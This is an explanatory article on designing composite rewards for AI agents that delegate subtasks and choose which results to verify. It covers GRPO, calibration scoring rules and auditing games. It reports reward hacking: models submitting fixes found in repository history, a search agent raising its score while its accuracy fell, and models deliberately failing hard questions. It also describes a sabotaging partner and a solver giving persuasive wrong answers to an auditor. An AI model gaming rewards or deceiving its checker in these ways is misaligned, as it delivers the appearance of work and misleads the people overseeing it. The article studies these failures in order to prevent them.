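# Combined rewards for AI agents that must decide when to trust and when to verify

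## The decision problem and the four things the reward measures

A composite reward is a single training score that combines several separately measured components. Developers use such scores to train AI agents that split a job into subtasks, delegate some of them to partners (other agents, tools or people), and then decide which results to trust and which to check. A result that looks fine can be wrong, but checking takes time and money, and an agent that checks everything loses most of the benefit of delegating. The developer wants the agent to finish the job, catch errors, report its confidence honestly and limit its effort. The composite reward scores each of these four goals and adds up the scores.

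An agent might be asked to refactor a software project (reorganize the code without changing what it does), fix the risky parts and prepare it for deployment. *SENTINEL*, a hackathon project by the developer XcodeAddy, reduces this kind of job to a simulation with up to twenty subtasks and five partners. At each step the agent sees one subtask, how much is at stake, and a trust score for each partner. It then picks one of four actions: delegate the subtask, delegate it and use one extra step to verify the result, do the work itself, or skip it.

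The partners differ in ways the agent cannot see directly. One is right 90% of the time but takes two steps. Another is quick and confident but wrong 40% of the time. A third is good only in its own field, and a fourth starts well but gets worse the more the agent uses it. The last behaves perfectly on low-stakes work and sabotages anything with stakes of 0.70 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation reshuffles the partners' labels before every run, so the agent can't memorize which one is the saboteur and has to infer it from behavior, even though the saboteur behaves excellently early on.

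Real orchestrators, which are agents that run other agents, have much the same options. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent can act in the environment itself, delegate or finish. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish three kinds of delegation. An agent can hand work to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, to an agent it has come to trust, or to one it doesn't know.

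Accepting every result unchecked is a bad policy on long jobs because errors compound. If failures are independent, the chance that a chain of delegated steps succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) works out this formula with and without checks. Twenty steps at 95% each all succeed only 36% of the time. Suppose a check at every step catches 80% of the errors, and every caught error gets fixed. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole chain 82% of the time. Independence is an idealization, and this calculation doesn't show whether twenty checks are worth doing, but the drop from 95% to 36% is the basic reason to train agents to do more than delegate.

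### How a score becomes behavior

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Here it is a language model that reads the job, the history and the trust scores and writes out the next action. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, and the reward is the number that the run earns. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward,

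J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, τ for a trajectory that the policy produces, and R(τ) for its reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the common training methods from this one expression. All of them run the policy many times, then make the actions in high-scoring runs more probable and the actions in low-scoring runs less so. Nothing the designer has in mind affects the update unless it shows up in R.

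"High-scoring" has to mean higher than something. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well a run should go, and compare the actual result with the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, drops the critic and compares responses with each other:

1. Give the current policy one prompt and sample a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. For an orchestrator, each response is a whole run of the job.
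2. Score every response.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is that response's advantage.
5. Adjust the parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can usefully move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

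Suppose four runs of the refactoring job score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the first run, suppresses the last and gets no signal from the middle two.

Step 4 discards scale, which matters when the reward is a composite. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, with two runs and two reward components, each of which is either 0 or 1. If one run scores 0 on both components, GRPO computes identical advantages whether the other run satisfies one component or both.

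The advantage also applies to the run as a whole. If the run ends badly for an unrelated reason, training discourages even a well-judged check at step 4 of the refactoring job. It also reinforces blind trust that happened to work out. The problem is worse in long delegated jobs. In the setting of *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a sub-agent often reports back only after dozens of steps, and the final reward arrives after several sub-agents have finished. SENTINEL reduces the problem by giving a reward at each step as well as a final score.

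Training usually updates only the orchestrator. *E³-Orch* (2026), for example, treats the agents under the orchestrator as a fixed part of the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that most projects building systems that investigate a question over many searches train a single planner, because training the whole hierarchy together is not yet practical. Since training doesn't change the other agents, the orchestrator can only get better at judging and using them.

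### Completion, error detection, calibration and efficiency

Each of the reward's four components is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Each proxy differs from that goal in an obvious way.

For completion, the designer wants a refactored project that works, but the training code measures the share of subtasks whose results pass an automatic check, such as a set of tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists realistic bugs in such checks, including a checker that accepts the first number in a response whatever follows it, and one that treats printed text as proof that a program is correct. Even a correct test can reward the wrong behavior. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, during training, models found existing fixes in a repository's version history, or recovered the target code from leftover build files, and submitted what they found. In one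 early run this happened in 12.33% of all attempts on a set of coding tasks called CodeWorld, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The code presumably worked, but the models had not done the task, and the skill they were practicing would be useless on a project with no existing answer to find. The developers removed the leaks they had identified.

The error-detection part of the score should make the agent skeptical. It is naturally measured by the detection rate, the share of partners' errors that the policy catches, but a policy can easily raise that rate by rejecting more of everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows how badly the detection rate can mislead on its own. Mahmud gave language models 114 pairs of hardware designs written in code, with one correct and one buggy version in each pair, and asked them to judge one design at a time. GPT-4.1 missed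 only 1.8% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, so GPT-4.1 looks like the better reviewer on missed bugs alone. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, against 1.8% for Haiku, and in a delegated job each of these false alarms means redoing work that was fine. Eight or nine of GPT-4.1's catches also rested on false technical claims, so they were not real catches. Mahmud tested finished models and did not train them on detection, so the result doesn't show that a detection reward causes over-rejection, only that a detection reward alone would not penalize it.

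Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. The designer wants confidence that helps with the next decision, so it should be low when a result needs a check and high when it doesn't. One common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A policy that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every result has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help decide which results to check. A second policy, also right 70% of the time, assigns 90% confidence to half its results and 50% to the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence shows which half to check. The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and an outcome coded as 0 or 1, separates the two policies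 (0.21 against 0.17, lower being better). It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a truthful probability gives the best expected score.

The last of the four measures is efficiency. The designer wants the agent to use no more effort than the job needs, but the training code counts something such as steps, tokens, tool calls, waiting time or money. An agent can keep these counts low by doing very little, and the counts don't distinguish wasteful checks from necessary ones. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 74 scenarios in which an agent may pay to test a partner's contribution, and calculates the best choice in each. Testing was best in 42 scenarios and skipping the test was best in 32, but a plain step count would treat skipping as a saving in all 74.

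Combining the components helps because each one partly makes up for gaps in the others. An efficiency term lowers the reward for an agent that checks everything, and a completion term lowers it for one that does nothing. How well this works depends on the sizes of the terms.

### Three meanings of trust calibration

The word "calibration" needs more care than the other three, because the literature uses "trust calibration" for at least three different things.

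One sense of calibration concerns the policy's confidence in its own answers. ECE and the Brier score usually measure calibration in this sense, and nearly all the training experiments that put calibration into a reward use it.

The policy's estimate of a partner's reliability can also be calibrated. Tomašev and colleagues define trust calibration as matching the trust placed in a delegatee to its true capabilities. They add that a delegator needs to know its own abilities, since it might do better to keep the task. In the refactoring job, both kinds of estimate therefore affect the same choice. One can be accurate when the other is not, so a policy that knows exactly how good its own code is may still trust the saboteur. In SENTINEL, the component named "trust calibration" is meant to concern the partners.

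An agent's estimate of its partner is hard to observe, so researchers often infer it from what the agent does. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) uses a task in which each check costs a coin and a missed error can be fatal, and measures trust by how much less an agent pays to check a partner with a good record. Agents checked a reliably correct partner far less than one with no history, but a single early failure largely prevented this reduction. Behavior, however, reflects both what the agent believes about the partner and what it decides to do about it. Chu and Huang separated the two with 36 pairs of partner histories. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but made the best choice on both histories in only 86% of them. In one case, a partner's failure called for a contract that paid for performance, but the model, though it had noticed the evidence, overpaid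 for a full guarantee. Simulated delegation tasks mostly concern trust as a decision about what to do, and their scores often don't separate belief from action.

The third meaning is a person's reliance on the policy, meaning whether the owner of the software project accepts the agent's work when it is good and questions it when it is bad. Only studies with people can measure this. A user may never read the policy's confidence scores, even if they are excellent, so an improvement in the first sense is not evidence of an improvement in the third.

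### Adding the components up

The formula that turns components into one score is the aggregation rule. The usual one is a weighted sum,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ,

where each R is a component and each w a fixed weight. The final score for SENTINEL's hardest task is 0.35 × completion + 0.30 × detection + 0.25 × calibration + 0.10 × efficiency. *AOrchestra* has a shorter version, which trades task performance against cost with a single weight, and *E³-Orch* combines performance and cost with a measure of whether the orchestrator's plans are well formed. Li and colleagues note that when developers train on people's preferences between outputs, aims such as accuracy, calibration, cost and safety enter only implicitly, through the raters' choices. A weighted sum at least makes the exchange rates visible.

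Here is what SENTINEL's weights do to two invented runs of the refactoring job:

| Component | Weight | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Error detection | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 0.755 | 0.785 |

Run B leaves four of the twenty subtasks undone and uses far more steps than run A, but it still earns the higher reward because it catches every error, while run A lets half of them through. The designer may have intended this. If an error that reaches deployment does more harm than a few missing subtasks, B is the better run and the weights rank the two correctly.

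But suppose run B caught every error by rejecting anything even slightly doubtful, and left four subtasks unfinished because it threw away correct work from its partner. If the designer would have preferred run A, the higher score goes with the worse outcome. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward while doing worse by the intended standard. The formal definition compares how two rewards rank whole policies. Reward hacking doesn't require any scheming by the policy, because GRPO reinforces whatever scored above the group's average. If rejecting anything doubtful scored above average, the policy will do more of it.

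In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a search agent, a language model that answers questions by querying a collection of documents, on a reward that was a weighted sum of five parts. The agent earned points for word overlap between its answer and the correct one, and for overlap between its answer and the passages it had retrieved. It lost points for tool calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed commands. Around training step 500, it got about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen to about 19.9%.

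Verma's explanation is that the other four parts of the reward were easier to earn and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. This was one run, and overfitting to the training questions can also lower accuracy on held-out questions. Still, about 88% of the agent's answers counted as grounded in the retrieved text while fewer were right, which fits Verma's account better than overfitting alone. The training score showed no sign of the problem at step 1,000 and collapsed only around step 1,300. Until then, the problem showed only in the accuracy Verma measured separately, on questions not used to compute the reward.

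## When checking is worth its cost

Judging the weights in a composite reward requires knowing what the agent should do when a partner returns a result. For a single result, a short calculation gives the answer before any training.

Suppose the result is right with probability p. Accepting a wrong result costs L, and redoing the work costs r. A check costs c. It flags a wrong result with probability d (the detection rate) and a correct one with probability f (the false-alarm rate). All costs are in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes. The agent redoes whatever the check flags, and redoing the work always gives a correct result.

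Accepting the result costs (1 − p)L on average. Checking costs c for certain. If the result is wrong, the agent also pays r when the check catches the error and L when it doesn't. If the result is right, a false alarm wastes r. The expected total is

c + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L] + pfr.

Checking is therefore cheaper than accepting when

c < (1 − p)d(L − r) − pfr.

The first term on the right is the saving from caught errors, and the second is the waste from false alarms. With L = 10, r = 2, c = 0.4, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the right-hand side is 7.2 − 7.3p, so checking beats accepting when p is below about 0.93. Redoing the work without looking at the result has a flat cost of 2 and beats checking when p is below about 0.44.

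| Chance the result is right | Accept | Check | Redo at once | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.00 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 2.00 | Check |
| 0.85 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 2.00 | Check |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | Check |
| 0.30 | 7.00 | 2.39 | 2.00 | Redo |

With these rewards, an agent should check even a partner that is right 90% of the time on every task, because a missed error loses 25 times as much reward as a check. But this depends on the quality of the check. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 caught nearly every bug but rejected most of the correct designs. With those error rates, an agent that obeyed every flag would do worse by checking the 90% partner than by accepting its work, even if checking lost no reward.

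The closest published version of this formula is the "verification surplus" in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). The paper models a worker who can do a task, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the output. Its formula leaves out false alarms but allows for the worker failing at the redo, which replaces L − r with something smaller. Detection also rises with effort, at a diminishing rate, so the worker has to decide how hard to check as well as whether to check. As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The fitted detection rate was only about 9%, and checking took about 62% as long as reading a case unaided, so such a check is worthwhile only if errors cause very large losses.

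The size of L matters as much as the partner's reliability. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored a shipping address for sixty days. The agent should use the address unchecked to send routine documents, but confirm it before sending something valuable. In the worked example, if the partner is right 85% of the time and only L changes, the agent should accept the result when L is below about 5.6, check it when L is between that value and 83, and redo the work without checking when L is higher. The check misses a tenth of the errors, so when the stakes are high enough, even a result that passes is too risky to use. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern, in which the agent declines to act instead of redoing the work.

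### What wrong confidence costs

The agent has to estimate p. Suppose it believes a result is 97% likely to be right when the truth is 85%. It accepts the result, expecting to lose 0.30, but loses 1.5 on average. It would have lost about 0.91 by checking, so overconfidence makes it lose about 0.6 more per result. If it instead believes 85% when the truth is 97%, it checks needlessly and loses about 0.28 more.

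Some miscalibration does no harm. An agent that gives a result a 60% chance of being correct when the true chance is 85% checks the result, which it should do anyway. Yet the Brier score penalizes this mistake more than the harmful one of estimating 97%. On average, a wrong probability adds the square of its distance from the truth to the score, which is 0.0625 for an estimate of 60% and 0.0144 for 97%. A calibration component in the reward therefore measures something related to good decisions, but not how much harm miscalibration does in this job.

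### Value of information

The expected value of information is the expected cost of the best decision available now, minus the expected cost of the best decision after seeing the new information. A check is worth making if the expected value of its information is greater than its fee.

In the worked example, a check is worth nothing when p is very high or very low. If p is 0.99, a flag lowers the chance that the result is right to about 85%. Keeping the flagged result then loses 1.54 on average, less than the 2 lost by redoing it. The agent should therefore keep the result whatever the check finds, and this holds whenever p is above about 0.986. Below about 0.30, the agent should redo the work whatever the check finds, so a check is worthless there too. A check is most valuable at p = 0.8, where keeping and redoing lose the same amount on average and a free check would save 1.36. Uncertainty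 about the partner is not enough to justify a check, because the finding must also be able to change what the agent does.

Wang and colleagues show that a check never changes the average expected loss from an action the agent has already chosen. With p = 0.85 again, an agent that accepts the result regardless has an expected loss of about 7.6 after a flag and 0.18 after a pass. Weighted by how often each happens, these average to exactly 1.5, the same as before the check. An agent that scored checks by how much they reduced this loss would therefore never run one. Language models more often run checks they don't need. In the benchmark by Chu and Huang, seven models ran 108 needless tests, 61 of which could not have lowered later costs at all.

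Evaluating checks one at a time can also mislead, because two checks may together justify an action that neither would justify alone. Wang and colleagues built a gate that decides whether an agent should verify what it remembers before acting. In one configuration on ToolSandbox's simulated tool-use tasks, the gate let through only 17% of safe actions when it looked one check ahead. When it considered pairs of checks, it let through all the safe actions and still no harmful ones, but average spending on checks rose from 0.059 to 1.213.

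In the main comparison on the same tasks, the gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed checking plan with the same inputs, and neither let a harmful action through. In a second environment, AppWorld, part of the method still saved 21.3%, but task success was slightly lower (28.0% against 30.5%). On ToolSandbox, task success was slightly higher than with the fixed plan (73.9% against 72.3%), but so was harm from all causes (7.03% against 6.82%), which includes runs where the agent planned the wrong action to begin with.

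### When the agent will meet the partner again

Checking a result can also change what the agent does later, so Chu and Huang define well-calibrated reliance as choosing the action with the lowest expected total cost over all remaining interactions.

Suppose a new partner has a 90% chance of being good (right 98% of the time) and a 10% chance of being poor (right 60% of the time). Its first result is then right with probability 0.942, just above the threshold of 0.93. Taken alone, the check saves about 0.32 and costs 0.40, so the agent should skip it. But a flag would raise the chance that the partner is poor from 10% to about 39%, and the agent would then do better to check the partner's later work. Averaged over the chance of a flag, that is worth about 0.073 for each later job. With two or more jobs to come, it covers the shortfall of 0.077, and the first check pays. (This assumes that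 the agent learns only whether the check raised a flag, and learns nothing from results it accepts.)

Ordinary work can provide the same kind of information. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent assigns three jobs, in fields X, Y and X again, and for each it can use a partner or pay for a guaranteed backup. Delegating the last job costs 3.18 if the partner succeeded on the first and 5.88 if it failed, while the backup costs 3.5. Besides saving money on the first job, using the partner for it therefore lowers the expected cost of the last job from 3.5 to about 3.27. The partner's skill in X has nothing to do with its skill in Y, so the outcome in Y has no value for the last decision, however much it reveals about the partner in general.

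### Partners that behave until the stakes rise

SENTINEL's saboteur works perfectly until the stakes reach 0.70. If a partner treats low and high stakes differently, a hundred clean low-stakes results are almost no evidence of how it will perform on the next high-stakes task. An agent that keeps one average trust score per partner will rate the saboteur's reliability at 0.97 or more when its true reliability at high stakes is near zero. The agent should estimate reliability separately for high-stakes tasks and focus its checks there.

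A partner that can adapt is harder to handle. If the agent always checks above 0.70 and never below, the partner can sabotage at 0.69. Economists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector who spends resources on each check faces someone who gains by cheating unobserved. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two language models, a solver that may give a wrong but persuasive answer and an auditor that may check it.

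Neither side has a stable fixed choice. If the auditor always checks, the solver learns not to cheat and the checks are wasted, but if the auditor then stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side randomizing at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Suppose cheating gains the solver 1 if undetected, and being caught leaves it 5 worse off than that. Auditing 20% of the time then makes cheating and honesty equally attractive. Suppose also that the auditor gains 4 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit, and loses another 1 if the audited answer was honest. The auditor is then indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the solver is honest 60% of the time.

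Doubling the penalty, so that the solver loses 10 when caught, lowers the equilibrium audit rate to 10% but leaves honesty at 60%. Honesty doesn't increase because the auditor checks less often as soon as cheating becomes rarer.

This result depends on the auditor being free to audit less. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an inspector who commits to audit rates in advance. If someone entitled to 1 can claim 2, and an audit would leave a false claimant 4 worse off, then auditing slightly more than a quarter of the larger claims makes honesty the better choice. In this setting, heavier penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the inspector. The required audit rate is the gain from lying divided by the penalty, so it rises with the stakes if the penalty stays the same. This suggests that an agent that delegates should set a checking rate for each level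 of stakes, choose which results to check at random, and keep to that rate even when a partner's record looks clean.

Random checks are also more likely to catch a fault when they are repeated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. Repeated audits are therefore useful against small, recurring faults, but much less useful against a partner who needs only one success on a critical subtask. They also deter only partners with something to lose. Audits can expose SENTINEL's saboteur but can't deter it, because it follows a script.

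Training against a scripted saboteur can't teach an agent to check unpredictably. When partners' behavior is fixed, some deterministic checking rule always does at least as well as a random one, so reinforcement learning doesn't favor random checking. An agent trained only in such a simulation may learn a rule that a real adversary could work out and evade.

Agarwal and colleagues trained both sides together, using GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. With fixed rewards, the solver still submitted wrong code in about 60% of its responses at the end of training, where the total includes responses in which it declined to answer. When a controller kept adjusting both models' rewards, the rate fell from 62% to 29%. On a separate set of coding tasks, the adaptively trained solver again submitted less wrong code, but it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks than one of the fixed-reward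 versions. Each variant had a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### One total cost instead of four scores

The calculation so far suggests a simpler reward than a weighted sum of completion, detection, calibration and efficiency. The designer can charge the agent for what happens:

R = −(c × checks + r × redone subtasks + L × accepted errors + U × unfinished subtasks),

where U is the cost of leaving a subtask undone. Detection and calibration don't appear. They matter only through the errors the agent accepts and the effort it wastes.

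A weighted sum also penalizes checks and accepted errors, but the penalties are hard to see. Suppose that, with SENTINEL's weights, efficiency is the share of a 100-step budget left unused, a check takes one step and redoing a subtask takes five (the step counts are invented). The efficiency weight is 0.10, so each check lowers the reward by 0.001. In a job with twenty subtasks and five partner errors, catching and fixing one error raises completion by a twentieth, which adds 0.0175 to the reward, and detection by a fifth, which adds 0.06. Accepting an error therefore lowers the reward 77.5 times as much as a check does.

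Raising the ratio from the worked example's 25 to 77.5, with the same check quality and relative effort of redoing work, moves the threshold for checking from 0.93 to about 0.98. Most of the 77.5 comes from rewarding the same correction twice, since the completion reward alone would give a ratio of 17.5 and a threshold of about 0.89. The ratio also depends on how many errors the partners make in a run. Catching an error is worth over 300 checks if it is the only one and fewer than 50 if there are ten, although the harm done by an error doesn't vary like this. Doubling the efficiency weight would halve all these ratios, so a designer who uses that weight to mildly encourage speed is also setting how much each check reduces the reward.

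Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list such double counting as a warning sign in a reward. In their example, a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, so it counts the same damage twice. They also recommend finding indifference points, where a reward rates a gamble and a safe alternative equally. Of nine published driving rewards they could test this way, seven ranked a trip that ended in a crash above leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The designer of a delegation reward can run the same test by choosing the p at which they would stop checking and comparing it with the threshold that the weights imply.

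A designer who deliberately rewards the same thing twice, so that errors count for more than missing subtasks, can get the same effect by setting L above U in the cost formula. The formula also removes the incentive to give work to a partner whose errors are easy to spot. Doing so can raise an agent's detection rate, but under the formula those errors only increase the total.

The single objective has its own problems because it depends on the value of L. Wang and colleagues point out that the designer must choose this value by hand where no measurable consequence exists. Damage to a reputation or harm that appears months later is easy to leave out, and if L is too low, even a perfectly trained agent will check too little. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers who bear less of the loss from failure than their employer does can rationally delegate too much, and a more capable AI system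 can make this worse.

A correct objective may also be hard to learn from. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a single reward for correct answers, reduced for each test and each attempt at running code. The model had to load files whose format it could only guess from their names. It learned to test before its first attempt every time, even when an attempt reduced the reward much less than a test did. When given estimated probabilities for each format, the trained model varied its testing with the size of these reductions, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The gain is small, but the change in behavior was the right one in theory. The agent needed a usable estimate of p, which it had not learned to form from the single objective.

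A total cost doesn't show what went wrong, either, because an agent that misses errors can have the same total as one that wastes checks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves a related result for systems that retrieve documents in several stages, which is that diagnosing a failure takes at least as many independent metrics as there are stages. This is a reason to keep measuring detection, false alarms, calibration and effort separately, even if only the total cost goes into the reward.

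The cost formula rewards accurate confidence only when it changes the agent's own choices. The agent that estimates 60% when the true probability is 85% isn't penalized, because it checks either way. If the project's owner or another agent also uses that estimate to make a decision, the reward doesn't account for the harm the error does there.

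## How to reward honest confidence without rewarding wrong answers

If the project's owner or another agent will act on the policy's stated confidence, the designer has to score that confidence directly. The score should be best when the stated confidence matches the true probability, and it should give the policy no reason to get things wrong on purpose. Several common scores fail one of these tests.

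Let p be the probability that an answer is right and q the confidence that the policy states. The answer can be the policy's own work or a partner's result that it passes on. In these terms, a scoring rule is proper if its average penalty is lowest at q = p, and strictly proper if every other q does worse. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so its average is

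p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The policy's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the truthful report is best.

Some reasonable-looking penalties encourage a policy to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. A policy that is right 70% of the time then has an average penalty of 0.42 if it states 70%, but only 0.30 if it states 100%. Squaring the distance removes the incentive to exaggerate.

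Log loss, the other widely used proper rule, is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with 99.9% confidence receives a penalty of about 6.9, and the penalty has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

### Why ECE makes a poor reward

Rewarding a low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't encourage informative confidence, even though ECE measures calibration directly. A policy can get a perfect ECE of zero by always stating its overall success rate. More informative confidence can't beat that score, and over a small number of results it usually does worse.

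The policy from earlier states 90% for half its results and 50% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Over twenty subtasks, ten at each level, chance alone gives it an average ECE of about 0.096. If it stated 70% for everything, the average would be lower, at about 0.072, because the success rate varies less in a group of twenty than in a group of ten. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), the honest policy's error is of order √(m/n) when n results fall into m groups, compared with 1/√n for a policy that puts them all in one group. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which honest forecasts have an ECE of at least 1/3, while the ECE from always forecasting 50% shrinks toward zero as forecasts accumulate.

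A policy that sees outcomes as it goes can also lower its ECE by lying. Suppose it has stated 50% for ten results and seven turned out right. If four plainly wrong results then arrive and the policy states 50% for those too, seven of the fourteen are right and the ECE is zero. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes this strategy of using later, certain outcomes to cancel earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) finds large gaps between the scores for honest and dishonest forecasts in almost all existing calibration measures.

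Researchers have since built calibration measures that make truthful forecasts optimal, but these still score a set of forecasts together. A proper scoring rule is simpler to use as a reward because it scores each stated confidence separately, so an agent can't offset an error in one by misstating another.

### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

When a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score is the whole reward, a policy can write nonsense, state zero confidence and receive a penalty of zero, which is the best possible score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds one point for a correct answer, so with stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

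They prove a theorem with two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. Among answers with truthful confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Both parts follow from the average Brier penalty above. The expected point for correctness is p, and subtracting the penalty leaves

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The squared gap is smallest at q = p, which proves the first part. The remaining term, p², increases with p, which proves the second.

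This reward also distinguishes between policies that ECE scores the same. A policy that is right 63% of the time and always states 63% confidence gets an average reward of 0.63², or about 0.40, per answer. A policy that is right just as often, but states 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones, averages 0.63.

Damani and colleagues then ask which other scoring rules would work in place of the Brier penalty. Let λ be the points for a correct answer, S(q, 1) the penalty when the answer is right and S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. A truthful policy expects

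W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

When p rises slightly, the penalties change in two ways. The policy is right more often, and it also states a higher confidence. The change in stated confidence has no effect on the average penalty to first order, because the truthful report is already at the minimum. The slope of W is therefore λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. For better answers never to earn less, the difference in brackets must not exceed λ for any p. (The last line of the derivation in *Beyond Binary Rewards* drops the λ, but the condition it arrives at is correct.)

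At a stated confidence of p, the Brier penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong one is 1 − 2p. This is never above 1, so one point for correctness is enough to offset it. For log loss, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of points can offset it. With log loss and one point for correctness, an honest answer at p = 0.3 has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The honest answer has the higher expected reward only when p is above about 0.65.

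### How much the penalty can weigh

The Brier penalty can go wrong in the same way if it counts for too much. Suppose the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier penalty. An honest answer then earns, on average,

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp).

At k = 1 and p = 0.3, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.09, which is higher than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. Doubling the weight to k = 2 lowers the expected reward to −0.12, so the deliberately wrong answer earns more. At this weight, the same is true for every question that the policy would get right less than half the time.

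GRPO would quickly train a model to give up on hard questions. If honest attempts at a hard question average a reward of −0.12, a single sampled response that gives up scores above the group average, and training reinforces it. Easy questions are unaffected, which makes the problem hard to notice. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that overall accuracy can even rise while a model learns to fail the hard questions on purpose. They call this confidence reward hacking and saw signs of it in models they trained with k = 2.

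Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards avoid it. They let the reward be any smooth function f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. Their starting point is that a policy able to be right with probability p can also be right with any lower probability, by writing gibberish some of the time. If truthful confidence earns more at some lower probability, the policy gains by making itself worse. The reward is safe if and only if three conditions hold:

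1. pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0 for every p. At the truthful report, the gain from stating slightly more confidence when right exactly balances the loss when wrong.
2. As stated confidence increases, f never falls and g never rises. This makes the truthful report a maximum and not a minimum.
3. At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0).

The last condition prevents deliberate errors. A truthful policy's expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), and by the second condition this gap never decreases as p increases, so if it isn't negative at p = 0, it isn't negative anywhere. A designer who already has a proper scoring rule therefore only needs to check that f(0) ≥ g(0).

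| Reward | If right | If wrong | f(0) − g(0) | Honest answer at p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Correctness − Brier | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0 | 0.09 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | −1 | −0.12 |
| Correctness − log loss | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | −∞ | −0.31 |
| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −1 | −0.21 |

A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 under all five rewards. A reward for correctness alone passes the test only weakly, because every stated confidence earns the same. If f strictly rises and g strictly falls, only the truthful report is optimal.

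In a weighted sum, k is the weight on the Brier penalty divided by the weight on correctness, and it must not exceed 1. SENTINEL's weights of 0.25 on calibration and 0.35 on completion would give a k of about 0.71, which is safe if the calibration component is a Brier penalty on the same subtasks as the completion component.

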